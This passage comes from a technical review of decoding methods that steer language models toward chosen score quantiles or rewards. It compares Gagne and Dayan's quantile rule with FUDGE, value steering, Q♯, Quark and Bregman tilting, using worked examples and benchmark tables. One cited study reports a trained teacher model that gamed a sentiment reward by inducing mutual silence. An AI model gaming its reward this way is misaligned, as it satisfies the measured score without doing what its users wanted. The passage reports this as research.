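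The networks learned mainly from sentences written by Reddit users, with only about 60,000 from GPT-2. So they predict how Reddit users would finish a sentence, but the outcome distribution depends on how the base model would finish it. GeDi and RAD have the same mismatch.

Later work on reasoning tasks found other weaknesses in this kind of predictor. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) calibrates process reward models, which score unfinished reasoning, so that their scores match the probability of reaching a correct answer. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) adapts its quantile method to predict eleven quantiles of this probability from hidden states. Some predicted quantiles crossed, so that a higher quantile level had a lower value. The extreme levels were also unreliable. When a program used levels above 0.8 to decide how many answers to sample,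 one model's accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, fell sharply.

Ma and colleagues prevented predicted quantiles from crossing by learning a single function that can only rise with the quantile level. For that model, this lowered the calibration error from 0.092 to 0.031 on MATH-500, which includes the training problems, but only from 0.433 to 0.423 on AIME, which was new to both methods. The AIME error fell much further for four of the other five models, but it stayed above 0.3 for all but one of the six, so predictions on unfamiliar problems were still far from accurate. Gagne and Dayan's networks also do nothing to prevent crossing, and their steering relies on the extreme quantile levels.

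*Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (2026) raises another objection, that a single hidden state has to hold everything relevant about the distribution before separate outputs can extract the quantiles. It instead inserts a special token for each quantile level into the input, so that each prediction can draw on different parts of the text. *DVPO* (2025) keeps a shared representation but averages several sets of quantile predictions to reduce noise. It uses the averaged predictions to train a language model instead of steering a frozen one.

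### From quantiles to weights

To steer, the user chooses α, and the network predicts the α-quantile of the prompt's own outcome distribution. This score becomes the threshold t, which stays the same until the text ends. At each step, Gagne and Dayan's program does the following:

1. It gets the base model's next-token probabilities and truncates them to at most 50 candidates.
2. It predicts the quantiles of the final score after each candidate.
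3. It estimates the share of each candidate's predicted distribution that lies below t, and uses this share as the token's weight.
4. It multiplies the probabilities by the weights, renormalises and samples a token.

If F(t | prefix + x) is the share of outcomes at or below t after token x, the rule is

p′(x) ∝ p(x) · F(t | prefix + x).

The program finds F by interpolating between the predicted quantiles. Suppose the threshold is −0.8, and a candidate token's 15% and 25% quantiles are −0.9 and −0.7. The threshold lies halfway between them, so the token's weight is 0.20. The weight is 0 if all of a token's outcomes lie above the threshold, and 1 if they all lie below it.

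In the worked example, the 0.26-quantile at the prompt is 0, because 6% of the texts score −10 and another 20% score 0.

| First token | Base probability | Share of outcomes at or below 0 | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.231 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.769 |

The products add up to 0.26, which is α. Each product is the probability that the base model picks that token and then finishes at or below the threshold, so their sum is the total probability of finishing at or below the threshold. This equals α because the threshold is the α-quantile, and the match is exact because the cumulative probability at the threshold is exactly 0.26. At α = 0.25, the threshold would still be 0 and the products would still add up to 0.26, slightly more than α. This difference becomes negligible when scores vary almost continuously.

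If the program samples B, it compares the two endings with the same threshold of 0. The bad ending gets a weight of 1 and the good ending gets 0, so every text that begins with B scores −10. The two texts that are still possible keep their original ratio of 0.06 to 0.20, and together they make up the lowest 26% of the base model's outcomes.

Keeping the threshold fixed is essential. If the program recalculated it after B, the 0.26-quantile would be 10, because only 20% of the texts that begin with B score −10. Both endings would then be at or below the threshold and keep their base probabilities, so 18.5% of all generated texts would score 10, the best possible score.

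Changing α does not push a token steadily up or down, as raising a control strength usually does.

| Requested part of the distribution | Threshold | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 6% | −10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lowest 26% | 0 | 0 | 0.231 | 0.769 |
| Lowest 76% | 4 | 0.658 | 0.079 | 0.263 |
| Everything | 10 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Highest 24% | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

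For the upper tail, Gagne and Dayan reverse the sign of all the scores and apply the same rule. Only B can lead to either extreme, so its probability is 1 in the first and last rows. The second token then determines which extreme is reached.

The weights are hardest to estimate for the most extreme settings of α. When α is 0.05, the correct weights average 0.05 across the base model's choices, so many of them are likely to be smaller. But the network predicts no quantiles below the 5% level. A token with a 4% chance of ending in the tail should get ten times the weight of one with a 0.4% chance, and the two cannot be distinguished by interpolating between the predicted quantiles.

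The rule also takes a lot of computation. The network is tiny, but its input is GPT-2's hidden state after each candidate token, so the program has to run GPT-2 on up to 50 candidates at every step. RAD also evaluates each candidate, but with a forecaster that can be much smaller than the base model.

### What the steered texts scored

Gagne and Dayan tested the rule on five short prompts, which ranged from the single word "I" to openings such as "This week is really busy," and "I think this is". They generated 500 texts for each setting and stopped each one at a full stop or after 40 tokens.

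For valence, they steered towards the lower tail with α at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05. They calculated the true thresholds from unsteered GPT-2 texts, so this tests the steering against the base model's own outcomes and not just the network's predictions. At every setting, all but a small percentage of the steered texts fell below the threshold, whereas exact weights would have put all of them below. This suggests that the mismatch between Reddit and GPT-2 was not too damaging for valence.

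Targeting was less accurate for the four emotions. With α at 0.05 for the upper tail, scores were much higher than for unsteered text, but Gagne and Dayan acknowledge that the method did not reliably hit the extreme quantile, which they attribute to the rarity of high scores. For the prompt "I think this is", the six highest admiration scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.84, while for "This week is really busy," they ranged from 0.19 to 0.73. A low score isn't necessarily a miss, because the threshold depends on the prompt, and a complaint about a busy week rarely leads to admiration.

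For one prompt, steering produced texts much more negative than any finished text in the unsteered sample. The six most negative unsteered completions of "This week is really busy," scored between −0.76 and −0.55, compared with −0.97 to −0.94 at α = 0.05. Sampling from a tail should have roughly this effect. If the 500 texts were split evenly among the prompts, each prompt had 100, and 100 draws from the lowest 5% reach about as far into the tail as 2,000 ordinary draws.

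The network also favoured words that express no obvious emotion but make one more likely later in the text. The top six determination texts for "This week is really busy," all continued with "but", as in "but we are working hard", while five of the top six anxiety texts continued with "and".

Many texts did not end within the limit.

| Setting | Unfinished texts out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 79 |
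| Negative valence, α = 0.5 | 77 |
| Negative valence, α = 0.25 | 113 |
| Negative valence, α = 0.05 | 111 |
| Positive valence, α = 0.5 | 79 |
| Positive valence, α = 0.25 | 82 |
| Positive valence, α = 0.05 | 74 |
| Determination, α = 0.05 | 67 |
| Admiration, α = 0.05 | 79 |
| Anxiety, α = 0.05 | 91 |
| Annoyance, α = 0.05 | 130 |

GPT-2 often writes run-on sentences, so steering did not create the problem. But the increase from 79 to 130 for annoyance is too large to plausibly be chance. Complaints may be longer than other sentences, in which case even exact weights would produce more unfinished ones. Another possible cause is that Gagne and Dayan cut the training sentences off at 32 tokens, so the network was not trained on the last eight positions.

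The classifiers limit what the results show, because they estimate how likely a rater is to call a sentence positive, not how positive it is. A routine announcement of a new version of Python scored 0.99, as high as sentences about the best experiences of someone's life. Sampling from the upper tail therefore gives texts that are clearly positive but not necessarily intensely positive. The same classifiers also scored the training sentences, and Gagne and Dayan did not add human ratings or a measure of fluency.

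### Inferring α from a text

The same rule can be used to estimate which α best fits an existing text. Gagne and Dayan calculate each token's reweighted probability under several values of α for either tail, then add up the logarithms. The value with the highest total is the best fit, and α = 1 is the unsteered model. A sentence with a valence of −0.97 was best fit by α = 0.1 for the lower tail. A more mixed sentence, with a valence of −0.66, was best fit by α = 0.25, because its positive words were too unlikely under the more extreme settings.

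With exact weights, a text's probability under a given α is its base probability divided by α if its score lies in the α tail, and zero otherwise. The best-fitting α is therefore the smallest one whose tail contains the text. In the worked example, this is 0.26 for C, the share of outcomes that score no higher than C. For a single text, the inferred α is essentially its rank by score among the possible completions of the prompt.

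To test the procedure, Gagne and Dayan generated 500 sentences at each of several settings and averaged the best-fitting values. The averages correlated with the true settings at more than 0.99. The procedure identified the correct setting 90% of the time from 500 sentences and 77% of the time from 50. These results show that different settings produce distinguishable text, but they are weak evidence that α = 0.05 yields the lowest 5% of outcomes, because the same network supplied the weights for generation and inference, and an error in its quantiles would affect both in the same way.

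They also applied the procedure to Reddit posts, comparing 192 users who reported a diagnosis of depression with 192 who did not, using 50 sentences from each. The average α was 0.92 for the first group and 0.97 for the second, where values below 1 mean a tendency towards negative endings. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01) but small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, so little can be inferred about an individual from their α.

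### Quark: training a model to write from a reward quantile

Gagne and Dayan name Quark as the most closely related work. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, also used quantiles of a score, but they fine-tuned the language model so that it would write from a given quantile on request. Their training repeats three steps:

1. The model writes texts for many prompts, and a reward function scores them.
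2. The program sorts all the texts collected so far by reward and divides them into equal groups, usually five. Each group has its own special token.
3. The model trains on texts from every group, with the group's token placed before the prompt. A KL penalty keeps it close to the original model.

The model always generates both new texts and final outputs using the top group's token. Generation therefore needs no predictor and no extra evaluations of candidate tokens, but each new reward requires another round of training.

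Quark's groups differ from Gagne and Dayan's quantiles because Quark pools the texts from all prompts. Suppose half the texts come from the worked example's prompt and half from the second prompt introduced earlier, where B's good and bad endings swap probabilities. The lowest 15% of the pool then consists of all the texts scoring −10. These are the lowest 6% of outcomes for the first prompt and the lowest 24% for the second. The same special token would therefore correspond to tails of different sizes, whereas Gagne and Dayan's α refers to the same share of outcomes at every prompt.

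The groups also shift during training. As the model improves, better texts enter the pool, and Lu and colleagues found that toxicity fell steadily in every group, including the worst. The top group's token eventually marks the best fifth of a pool that is much better than the original model's output. This suits their aim of removing unwanted behaviour, but it means the token does not correspond to a fixed share of the base model's outcomes.

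Lu and colleagues tested Quark on GPT-2 large, using the toxicity test from the DExperts paper. Quark gave at least one toxic continuation for 3.5% of prompts, compared with 4.4% for PPO and the 12.8% reported in the DExperts paper for its own method. Quark's perplexity was 12.5, against 11.3 for the unchanged model. The comparison with PPO is the most reliable because Lu and colleagues ran PPO themselves, whereas they copied the older methods' results, which were scored with an earlier version of the commercial toxicity classifier. When steering negative prompts towards positive text, Quark succeeded 46.6% of the time, PPO 43.1% and DExperts 36.4%.

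Ablations by Lu and colleagues show why the lower groups are useful even if the user only wants the best texts. Training on the top group alone reduced the average toxicity of the worst continuation from 0.194 to 0.115, but the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43 and perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9. They suspect that the model overfitted to a narrow set of texts. Using more groups also lowered toxicity, because the top group was then smaller and better, but it slightly reduced fluency.

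Later fine-tuning methods let the user request a score directly. *HelpSteer2* (2024) trains a model to write answers with given attribute scores, using a Llama 3 70B reward model to label the examples. Its SteerLM 2.0 method scales each predicted reward r to between 0 and 1, then converts it into a Beta distribution with parameters 24r and 24 − 24r, which has a mean of r and a standard deviation of at most 0.1. This distribution represents uncertainty about the score of a finished answer, whereas Gagne and Dayan's represents the range of scores an unfinished text could receive depending on how it ends.

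### The argument against discriminators and Q-values

Gagne and Dayan criticize GeDi, FUDGE and similar methods for using classifiers to bias the next-token logits heuristically. They object that Q-value methods such as ILQL provide only an expected score, which doesn't let a user target a particular quantile. They also regard prompting as largely trial and error, even though it often works.

They argue that their rule is principled because its weights follow from the target, which is the lower tail. If every outcome after a token lies above the threshold, choosing that token would make the target impossible to reach, so its weight should be 0. If every outcome lies below the threshold, the rule leaves the token's probability unchanged before renormalisation. Otherwise, the weight is the share of outcomes below the threshold. The user sets α, which has a meaning before any text is generated,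 instead of trying different strengths and reading the results.

The criticism that these methods rely on heuristics fits GeDi's exponent of 30 and its filter, but it is less obviously fair to FUDGE, which follows Bayes' rule at its default strength.

Gagne and Dayan make no direct comparison with earlier methods because, they say, none of them targets quantiles. They therefore had no existing method to compare against for hitting the lowest 5%. A simpler comparison was still possible, in which each method writes negative sentences from the same five prompts and the same classifier scores them. They present the work as a proof of principle on an old model and leave a comparison with fine-tuning methods such as Quark to future research.

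A later paper, *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), does compare a distributional predictor with value steering, though with a different aim. Its method learns the distribution of rewards that the base model would get from each prefix. Like Gagne and Dayan's method, it trains on final outcomes instead of bootstrapping. It then weights each token, as in Cohen and colleagues' derivation, by the average of exp(reward/η) over that token's predicted reward distribution, where a smaller η means stronger steering. The distribution does not depend on η, so one predictor works for many strengths, just as one quantile network works for many values of α.

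In the worked example with η = 2, B's weight would be 0.8 · e⁵ + 0.2 · e⁻⁵, or about 119, almost all of which comes from the good ending. This gives B a probability of 0.90, compared with 0.607 under value steering at the same strength.

Zhou and colleagues also deal with the mismatch between training and steering. The steered model writes the beginning of each training text, and the base model finishes it. The predictor therefore trains on the kinds of prefixes that steering produces, but its target is still the base model's outcome distribution.

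On MATH-500, a predictor with 1 billion parameters raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 43.9% to 46.7%, compared with 45.3% for value steering. The KL divergence was 8.7, compared with 26.8 for value steering. Replacing the distributional loss with squared error lowered accuracy by 2 points on a validation set from the same source. Each answer was either right or wrong, so a single probability fully describes the reward distribution. The experiments therefore test the exponential weight and the training procedure more than the benefit of predicting a full distribution of scores.

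## Is the distribution-aware rule different from FUDGE and from value steering?

Gagne and Dayan claim that their rule's weights are principled, while many earlier ones are heuristic, and that predicting the distribution of scores allows control that an expected score does not. The first claim is hardest to defend when the rule is compared with FUDGE, which already follows Bayes' rule. The second has to hold when the rule is compared with value steering, which also looks ahead to the finished text but predicts only the mean score.

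### The quantile rule as a case of FUDGE

FUDGE multiplies each token's base probability by the probability that the finished text will have a chosen attribute. Let the attribute be "the finished text scores at or below t", where t is the α-quantile of the prompt's outcome distribution. Then

P(attribute | prefix + x) = P(score ≤ t | prefix + x) = F(t | prefix + x).

The left-hand side is FUDGE's weight at a control strength of 1, and the right-hand side is Gagne and Dayan's. With exact predictions, the two rules give the same probabilities at every step. In the worked example, a perfect FUDGE classifier for "scores 0 or less" would output 0 after A, 0.2 after B and 1 after C, which are the quantile rule's weights for the lowest 26% of outcomes. The argument that FUDGE's weights amount to exact conditioning therefore applies unchanged to the quantile rule.

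So the distribution-aware rule and FUDGE are both principled methods, while methods with a tuned exponent are heuristic. If we square the quantile weights in the example, B's probability falls from 0.231 to 0.057, and the texts no longer keep the proportions they had in the lowest 26%. The same objection applies to GeDi's exponent of 30 and to later uses of FUDGE at strengths in the hundreds. In 2021, Yang and Klein similarly noted that GeDi relied on several heuristics and presented FUDGE as following the Bayesian formula more closely.

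### What the predicted distribution adds to FUDGE

The quantile rule differs from FUDGE in one way: it sets its threshold relative to the prompt. A FUDGE user names a fixed attribute, such as "scores −10", whose frequency depends on the prompt. As in the comparison with Quark, texts scoring −10 make up 6% of the first prompt's outcomes and 24% of the second's, whereas a given α covers the same share of both. The quantile rule suits someone who wants the gloomiest plausible continuation of any opening, but an absolute threshold makes more sense for keeping text below a fixed level of toxicity.

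A predicted distribution also covers every threshold, whereas an ordinary FUDGE classifier covers one. To cover them all, a FUDGE user could give the classifier the threshold as an extra input. Yang and Klein did something similar for poetry with a rhyme classifier that received the required sound and the number of syllables left, and they described such classifiers as families of related predictors. A classifier that accepts any t would estimate F(t | prefix). The quantile network represents the inverse of this function, taking a share of outcomes and returning a score. The FUDGE user would still need to find each prompt's α-quantile, for example by sampling a few hundred completions and scoring them. The quantile network saves this work, but FUDGE could sample from the same distribution.

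The third difference is that the user knows in advance how far the rule will move the model. Over whole texts, the KL divergence of the exactly conditioned model from the base model is −log h(prompt), where h(prompt) is the attribute's probability under the base model. For the lower α tail, this probability is α for every prompt, so the divergence is always log(1/α).

| α | KL divergence over whole texts | Largest increase in any text's probability |
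|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 nats | 2 times |
| 0.25 | 1.39 nats | 4 times |
| 0.05 | 3.00 nats | 20 times |

With the fixed attribute "scores −10", the divergence would be 2.81 nats at the first prompt and 1.43 at the second. The divergence between two models over whole texts is the expected sum of their next-token divergences, and the rule spreads this total unevenly over the text. For the lowest 26% in the worked example, the first token contributes 0.976 nats and the second contributes 0.371 on average, for a total of log(1/0.26), or 1.347.

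However, a known divergence does not guarantee good text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) trained a model to play a teacher, with a reward for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. With divergence limited to 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, the model learned to bring about mutual silence. This added some divergence at the start but little afterwards, because silence is easy to continue once it has begun. The quantile rule similarly limits the total change, but it doesn't ensure that the score rewards something the user wants.

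### Averaging before or after exponentiating

For value steering, the relevant standard is exponential tilting of whole texts:

q(text) = p(text) · exp(λ · score) / Z.

This distribution gives the best trade-off between expected score and divergence from the base model. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising model outputs, includes a short derivation. Suppose we maximise λ times the expected score minus KL(q‖p), with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1. Setting the derivative for each text to zero gives

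log(q/p) = λ · score + constant,

which is the formula above. The objective is strictly concave, so there is only one maximum. It follows that no distribution with the same or a smaller divergence has a higher expected score.

To sample from it one token at a time, the program weights each token by the average of exp(λ · score) over the base model's completions after it. Multiplying the ratios of successive averages along the text cancels the intermediate averages, as happens with FUDGE's probabilities, and leaves exp(λ · score) divided by Z. Value steering averages the scores before exponentiating. With λ = 0.5, the two orders give very different weights for B.

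| First token | Exponential of the mean | Mean of the exponential | Probability, value steering | Probability, exact tilting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.39 | 7.39 | 0.372 | 0.093 |
| B | 20.09 | 118.73 | 0.607 | 0.901 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.020 | 0.005 |

A and C each lead to a single score, so it makes no difference whether we average before or after exponentiating. B's outcomes vary, and the exponential gives most of the weight to its good ending. Exact tilting treats B as if it always scored 9.55 (the logarithm of 118.73, divided by λ), while value steering treats it as if it always scored 6. The gap narrows as λ gets smaller, and at λ = 0.01 the equivalent score under exact tilting is 6.3.

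With a positive multiplier, exact tilting gives a token more weight when its possible outcomes vary widely, because later steering can select the good ones. It is therefore no more cautious than value steering.

Exact tilting also steers more strongly than value steering at the same multiplier. After both tokens, exact tilting reaches a mean score of 9.39 at a divergence of 1.02 nats, and value steering reaches 7.56 at 0.41 nats. Lowering exact tilting's multiplier to about 0.24 brings its divergence down to 0.41 nats as well. Its mean score is then 7.64, and B's probability is 0.64, close to the 0.61 under value steering. So most of the difference in B's probability at the same multiplier (0.901 under exact tilting, 0.607 under value steering) comes from stronger steering, and a small part from better use of the same divergence.

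The means are much more misleading if the user wants low scores. With λ = −0.5, value steering favors C over B, because C's mean is 0 and B's is 6. The program almost always picks the bad ending after B, but B's probability falls to 0.053, so only 5.3% of texts score −10, compared with 6% without steering. Averaging the exponentials instead gives B a probability of 0.97. This supports Gagne and Dayan's second claim, since a predictor of means alone can't identify the branch that contains the worst outcomes.

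### A case where more steering lowers the score

Zhou and colleagues objected to value steering on these grounds, so they developed Q♯, which averages the exponentials. *PITA* (2025), a later method that learns from preferences, uses the same formula.

Their counterexample to Mudgal and colleagues' rule has two branches. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right, the base model gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.05. Value steering prefers the left branch and, as the multiplier grows, chooses it every time. With a large enough multiplier, exact tilting always goes right and then picks the path with a reward of 1.

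Suppose the base model chooses each branch half the time. At λ = 10, value steering goes left 62% of the time and gets an average reward of 0.44, because it still finds the good path when it goes right. At λ = 100, it goes left 99% of the time and the average falls to 0.11. Exact tilting averages 0.997 at λ = 10. This failure of value steering is more serious than the one in the running example, because raising λ lowers the average reward even with perfect forecasts.

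Zhou and colleagues also argue that value steering can diverge further from the base model while getting less reward. At very large multipliers, they give its divergence as log(1/p_L) and that of exact tilting as log(1/p_R), where p_L and p_R are the base probabilities of going left and right. The second figure leaves out the choice after going right, which adds log 20, or about 3 nats, to the divergence over whole texts. With this included, value steering diverges further only if p_L is less than a twentieth of p_R, not merely smaller than p_R. If the two branches are equally likely, exact tilting diverges by 3.69 nats and value steering by 0.69, so exact tilting gets its higher reward by moving further from the base model.

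Exact tilting also depends more on rare successes in the training data. If the training set has 20 completions of the right branch, there is a 36% chance that none of them succeeds. A predictor that learned a success probability of 0 would give the branch a weight of 1 at λ = 10, instead of the correct weight of about 1,100. Rare successes also affect Zhou and colleagues' bound on the method's error. For right-or-wrong rewards, the bound includes the ratio of failures to successes, which is 19 for this branch and 0.25 for one that succeeds 80% of the time.

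### Q♯'s results

Zhou and colleagues first tested Q♯ on a task in which a model has to find a path through a star-shaped graph, given its edges, a start at the centre and a goal at the end of one arm. Ordinary training teaches the model a faulty shortcut. It picks an arm at random and follows it to the end, so with five arms it succeeds a fifth of the time. Q♯ and value steering both corrected this almost perfectly, while two methods that retrain the model, REINFORCE and RPO, did no better than the shortcut. Once the model has chosen an arm, the outcome is nearly certain, so there is almost no spread in outcomes for Q♯ and value steering to treat differently. That would explain why they did equally well.

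In the mathematics tests, the 1-billion-parameter predictor steered both Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tests included GSM8K, whose school arithmetic problems are easier than those in MATH.

| Base model and benchmark | Accuracy, no steering | Accuracy, value steering | Accuracy, Q♯ | KL, value steering | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
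| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯ was more accurate in all four cases, by 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points, and diverged much less from the base model. When the program sampled eight answers and took the most common one, the largest gain was for Llama 3 on MATH, where Q♯ raised accuracy from 34.3% to 37.9% and value steering did not change it. The small predictor also raised the accuracy of a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a predictor with 3 billion parameters raised it to 64.1%.

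Zhou and colleagues also varied the multiplier on GSM8K validation problems. Q♯ reached higher accuracy than value steering at the same divergence, so stronger steering alone doesn't explain its advantage there. Value steering was also harder to tune, because as the multiplier grew, its divergence rose quickly and its accuracy fell below that of the unsteered model.

These results do not isolate the choice between averaging first and exponentiating first. Q♯ also trains on prefixes that steering produces and uses a different loss, and both changes help. With one round of training instead of two, accuracy on validation problems fell from 83.5% to 82.3% on GSM8K and from 68.5% to 67.4% on MATH. Switching to squared error lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2 points on MATH. These effects are about as large as Q♯'s advantage over value steering, and none of the reported ablations changes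 only the formula for the weight.

### For a yes-or-no score, the mean is the whole distribution

Defenders of value steering have a good reply to these experiments. Because each answer was either right or wrong, the probability h of a right answer describes the whole reward distribution and is also the expected reward. A value network therefore contains everything Q♯ needs, and a program could apply the exact rule by using the weight

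1 + (e^λ − 1) · h

instead of e^(λh). The two agree when h is 0 or 1 but differ in between. Zhou and colleagues mostly used λ = 10, at which the exact weight is proportional to h + 0.000045. Unless success is extremely unlikely, this is FUDGE's rule.

| Chances of success after two tokens | Preference for the better token, FUDGE | Exact tilting, λ = 10 | Value steering, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
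| 1% and 2% | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 1.1 times |
| 40% and 50% | 1.25 times | 1.25 times | 2.7 times |
| 50% and 100% | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 148 times |

At this multiplier, value steering changes the relative probabilities of two tokens too much when both are fairly likely to lead to success, and hardly at all when both are unlikely to. The excessive change is one plausible reason for its large divergences on problems the base model can often solve.

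Q♯'s predictor is also close to FUDGE's. For right-or-wrong rewards, its distributional loss reduces to the log loss of a classifier trained on prefixes labelled with the final outcome. Zhou and colleagues note that FUDGE comes from Bayes' rule and does not solve their trade-off between reward and divergence. That is correct for a finite multiplier λ, but the practical difference is negligible at λ = 10. The mathematics experiments therefore test FUDGE against value steering, with better training data for the FUDGE-like method, more than they test distributions against means.

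Estimation errors seem to matter more than the choice of formula. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, perfect predictions at λ = 10 would raise that to 99.6%, but Q♯ raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on MATH by less than 3 points. Truncation may account for some of the shortfall, but most of it must come from the predictor's errors in estimating which partial solutions will succeed.

Yu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring More, Reasoning Better*, prove a related result for training diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The usual training signal for an answer compares its reward with the average reward for the same prompt. They exponentiate the rewards first, and show that with right-or-wrong rewards this only multiplies the original signal by a positive factor. With an exponential coefficient of 1, the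 factor is 1.47 for a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time and 0.67 for one it solves 90% of the time. The change gives harder problems more weight but needs no information beyond the solve rate.

With a graded score, however, distributions with the same mean can have very different spreads. Gagne and Dayan found, for example, that the valence of sentences beginning "This is the" was close to bimodal. *DFPO* (2026) argues more generally that an expected value discards information about uncertainty, but like *DVPO*, it uses its predicted quantiles to train a model rather than to steer a frozen one.

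Even for graded scores, a program doesn't always need the full distribution. Zhou and colleagues point out that a network could learn the average of exp(λ · score) directly by regression. That network would work for only one multiplier λ, just as an ordinary FUDGE classifier works for only one threshold. In both comparisons, the distribution's main advantage is that a user can change the multiplier or threshold without training another network.

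### Who makes the remaining choices?

Mudgal and colleagues can also reply that their rule is exactly optimal for the objective they set, which covers one token at a time and assumes the base model writes the rest. They point out that measuring divergence over whole texts favours methods that optimise that divergence directly. Q♯ has this advantage in Zhou and colleagues' comparison.

The program usually steers the later tokens too, which almost eliminates the bad ending after B in the worked example. Value steering therefore scores B too low, but it largely protects the user from that ending.

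This changes if the last draw is outside the model's control. Suppose B is a risky joke, and the score depends on whether the user replies warmly or angrily. The program can choose whether to make the joke but cannot change how likely each reply is.

| Rule for the first token, λ = 0.5 | Probability of B | Mean score | Share scoring −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.300 | 3.8 | 6% |
| Value steering | 0.607 | 5.1 | 12% |
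| Averaging the exponentials | 0.901 | 5.8 | 18% |

Value steering doubles the chance of the worst outcome, and averaging the exponentials triples it. The second rule is also no longer optimal here. Its derivation assumes, as Zhou and colleagues state explicitly, that the program can shift probability between all possible endings by accepting some divergence, but the program can't do this for a user's reply. Their general formula averages ordinary values over outside events and exponentiates only over the model's own choices. Here that gives B a probability of 0.607, so value steering best trades expected score against divergence.

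Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, explain the difference using control theory. They put separate weights on divergence in an agent's choices and divergence in the system's response. Exponentiating over the response with a positive weight makes the agent optimistic, as if it could partly control favourable events. A negative weight makes it pessimistic, and fixing the response at its true probabilities gives the ordinary average.

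FUDGE and the quantile rule depend on the same assumption. If the user's reply decides B's outcome, targeting the lowest 26% still gives B a probability of 0.231, but 80% of those conversations then go well, so 18.5% of all outcomes score 10 instead of landing in the lower tail. Conversations in which the user's reply decides the outcome are common, such as the one between the teacher and student in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. A predicted distribution shows that B is risky, which a mean of 6 does not, but the program needs a different rule to act on that information.

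### An update that beat the exponential

The case for exponential tilting also assumes that change is measured by KL divergence and that the score is accurate. *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2026) tests a different measure of change on coding and mathematics problems. A model attempts a problem, receives written feedback and tries again. Each candidate token's score is the increase in its log-probability when the feedback is added to a prompt that already contains the earlier attempt.

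Their method maximises the expected score minus a cost for moving away from the model's probabilities. If the cost is KL divergence, the result is the usual exponential tilt. They also tried a cost that makes large relative changes to unlikely tokens much more expensive, which gives

p′(x) = p(x) / [1 + p(x) · (c − η · s(x))],

where s(x) is the score, η sets the strength and the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. For an unlikely token, the change in log-probability shrinks in proportion to the token's own probability. Take a token with probability 0.001 and a score 3 above the relevant average. At the strengths used in the experiments, the exponential tilt could multiply its probability by up to 20, while the alternative could raise it by at most 17%.

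Block and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to compare the updates on four benchmarks, each with two prompting methods. After five rounds, the alternative had the highest average accuracy in all eight settings. The table shows the four settings in which each new prompt combines several earlier attempts.

| Benchmark | Prompting only | Exponential tilt | Alternative update |
|---|---|---|---|
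| LiveCodeBench | 43.6% | 45.9% | 47.0% |
| MBPP+ (hard problems) | 72.9% | 77.5% | 78.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 80.7% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| HMMT February 2025 | 68.7% | 74.5% | 74.6% |

The distribution-aware rule outperformed the exponential tilt by 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points across the eight settings, though the smallest differences were within sampling error. With the simpler prompting method on AIME, it also reduced how often the model repeated an answer that the feedback had marked as wrong. The repeat rate was 44.3% with prompting alone, 29.9% with the exponential tilt and 21.7% with the distribution-aware rule.

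These results are consistent with the proof that exponential tilting is optimal, because the score here measures a token's response to feedback and does not forecast the finished text's score. But they suggest that a weight with a sound derivation can perform worse than another when the score is unreliable for rare tokens. Learned values and quantiles may well have the same weakness, since the networks are trained on few examples of such tokens. Nobody has yet combined this update with a forecast of the outcome distribution.

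### The experiment that would settle the practical question

A fair test would use a graded score with substantial spread, such as human-rated sentiment or the quality of a long answer, and would give every rule the same forecasts. Researchers would sample completions from one base model, including completions of prefixes written under steering, and train one network to predict the distribution of final scores. Each predicted distribution would provide the mean for value steering, the average exponential of the score for exact tilting, and the share of outcomes below a threshold for the quantile rule. The candidate tokens, truncation and training data would also be the same, so the rules would differ only in the weight they give each token.

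Comparing the rule with FUDGE requires training a second network of the same size on the same texts to predict whether the score falls below a given threshold, with the threshold as an input. If this network produces texts in the lowest 5% as often as the quantile network does, and its texts are as fluent, the choice between them is a matter of convenience. Rejection sampling could provide a correct reference for both, but it would need an average of 20 complete drafts for each text it keeps at α = 0.05.

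To compare value steering with exact tilting, the researchers would adjust each multiplier until both rules had the same divergence over whole texts, then compare mean scores, the share of very low scores and human ratings of fluency. In the worked example, the means at equal divergence are 7.56 and 7.64, and that difference would reach two standard errors only with about 16,000 texts per rule. The prompts should therefore include some like Zhou and colleagues' counterexample, where a branch with a low average contains a rare excellent outcome. A separate set of conversations should leave the final reply to a simulated user.

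## Producing the worst outcomes and avoiding them: risk measures in decoding

The quantile rule can make a model produce texts from the worst 5% it could write, but a user worried about rare failures usually wants to avoid them. The term "risk-sensitive" covers both aims, since it describes any choice that depends on how widely outcomes vary as well as on their average. A risk-averse chooser accepts a lower average score to make bad outcomes rarer or milder, while a risk-seeking one accepts it for a chance at very good outcomes.

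### Two ways to score a risky token

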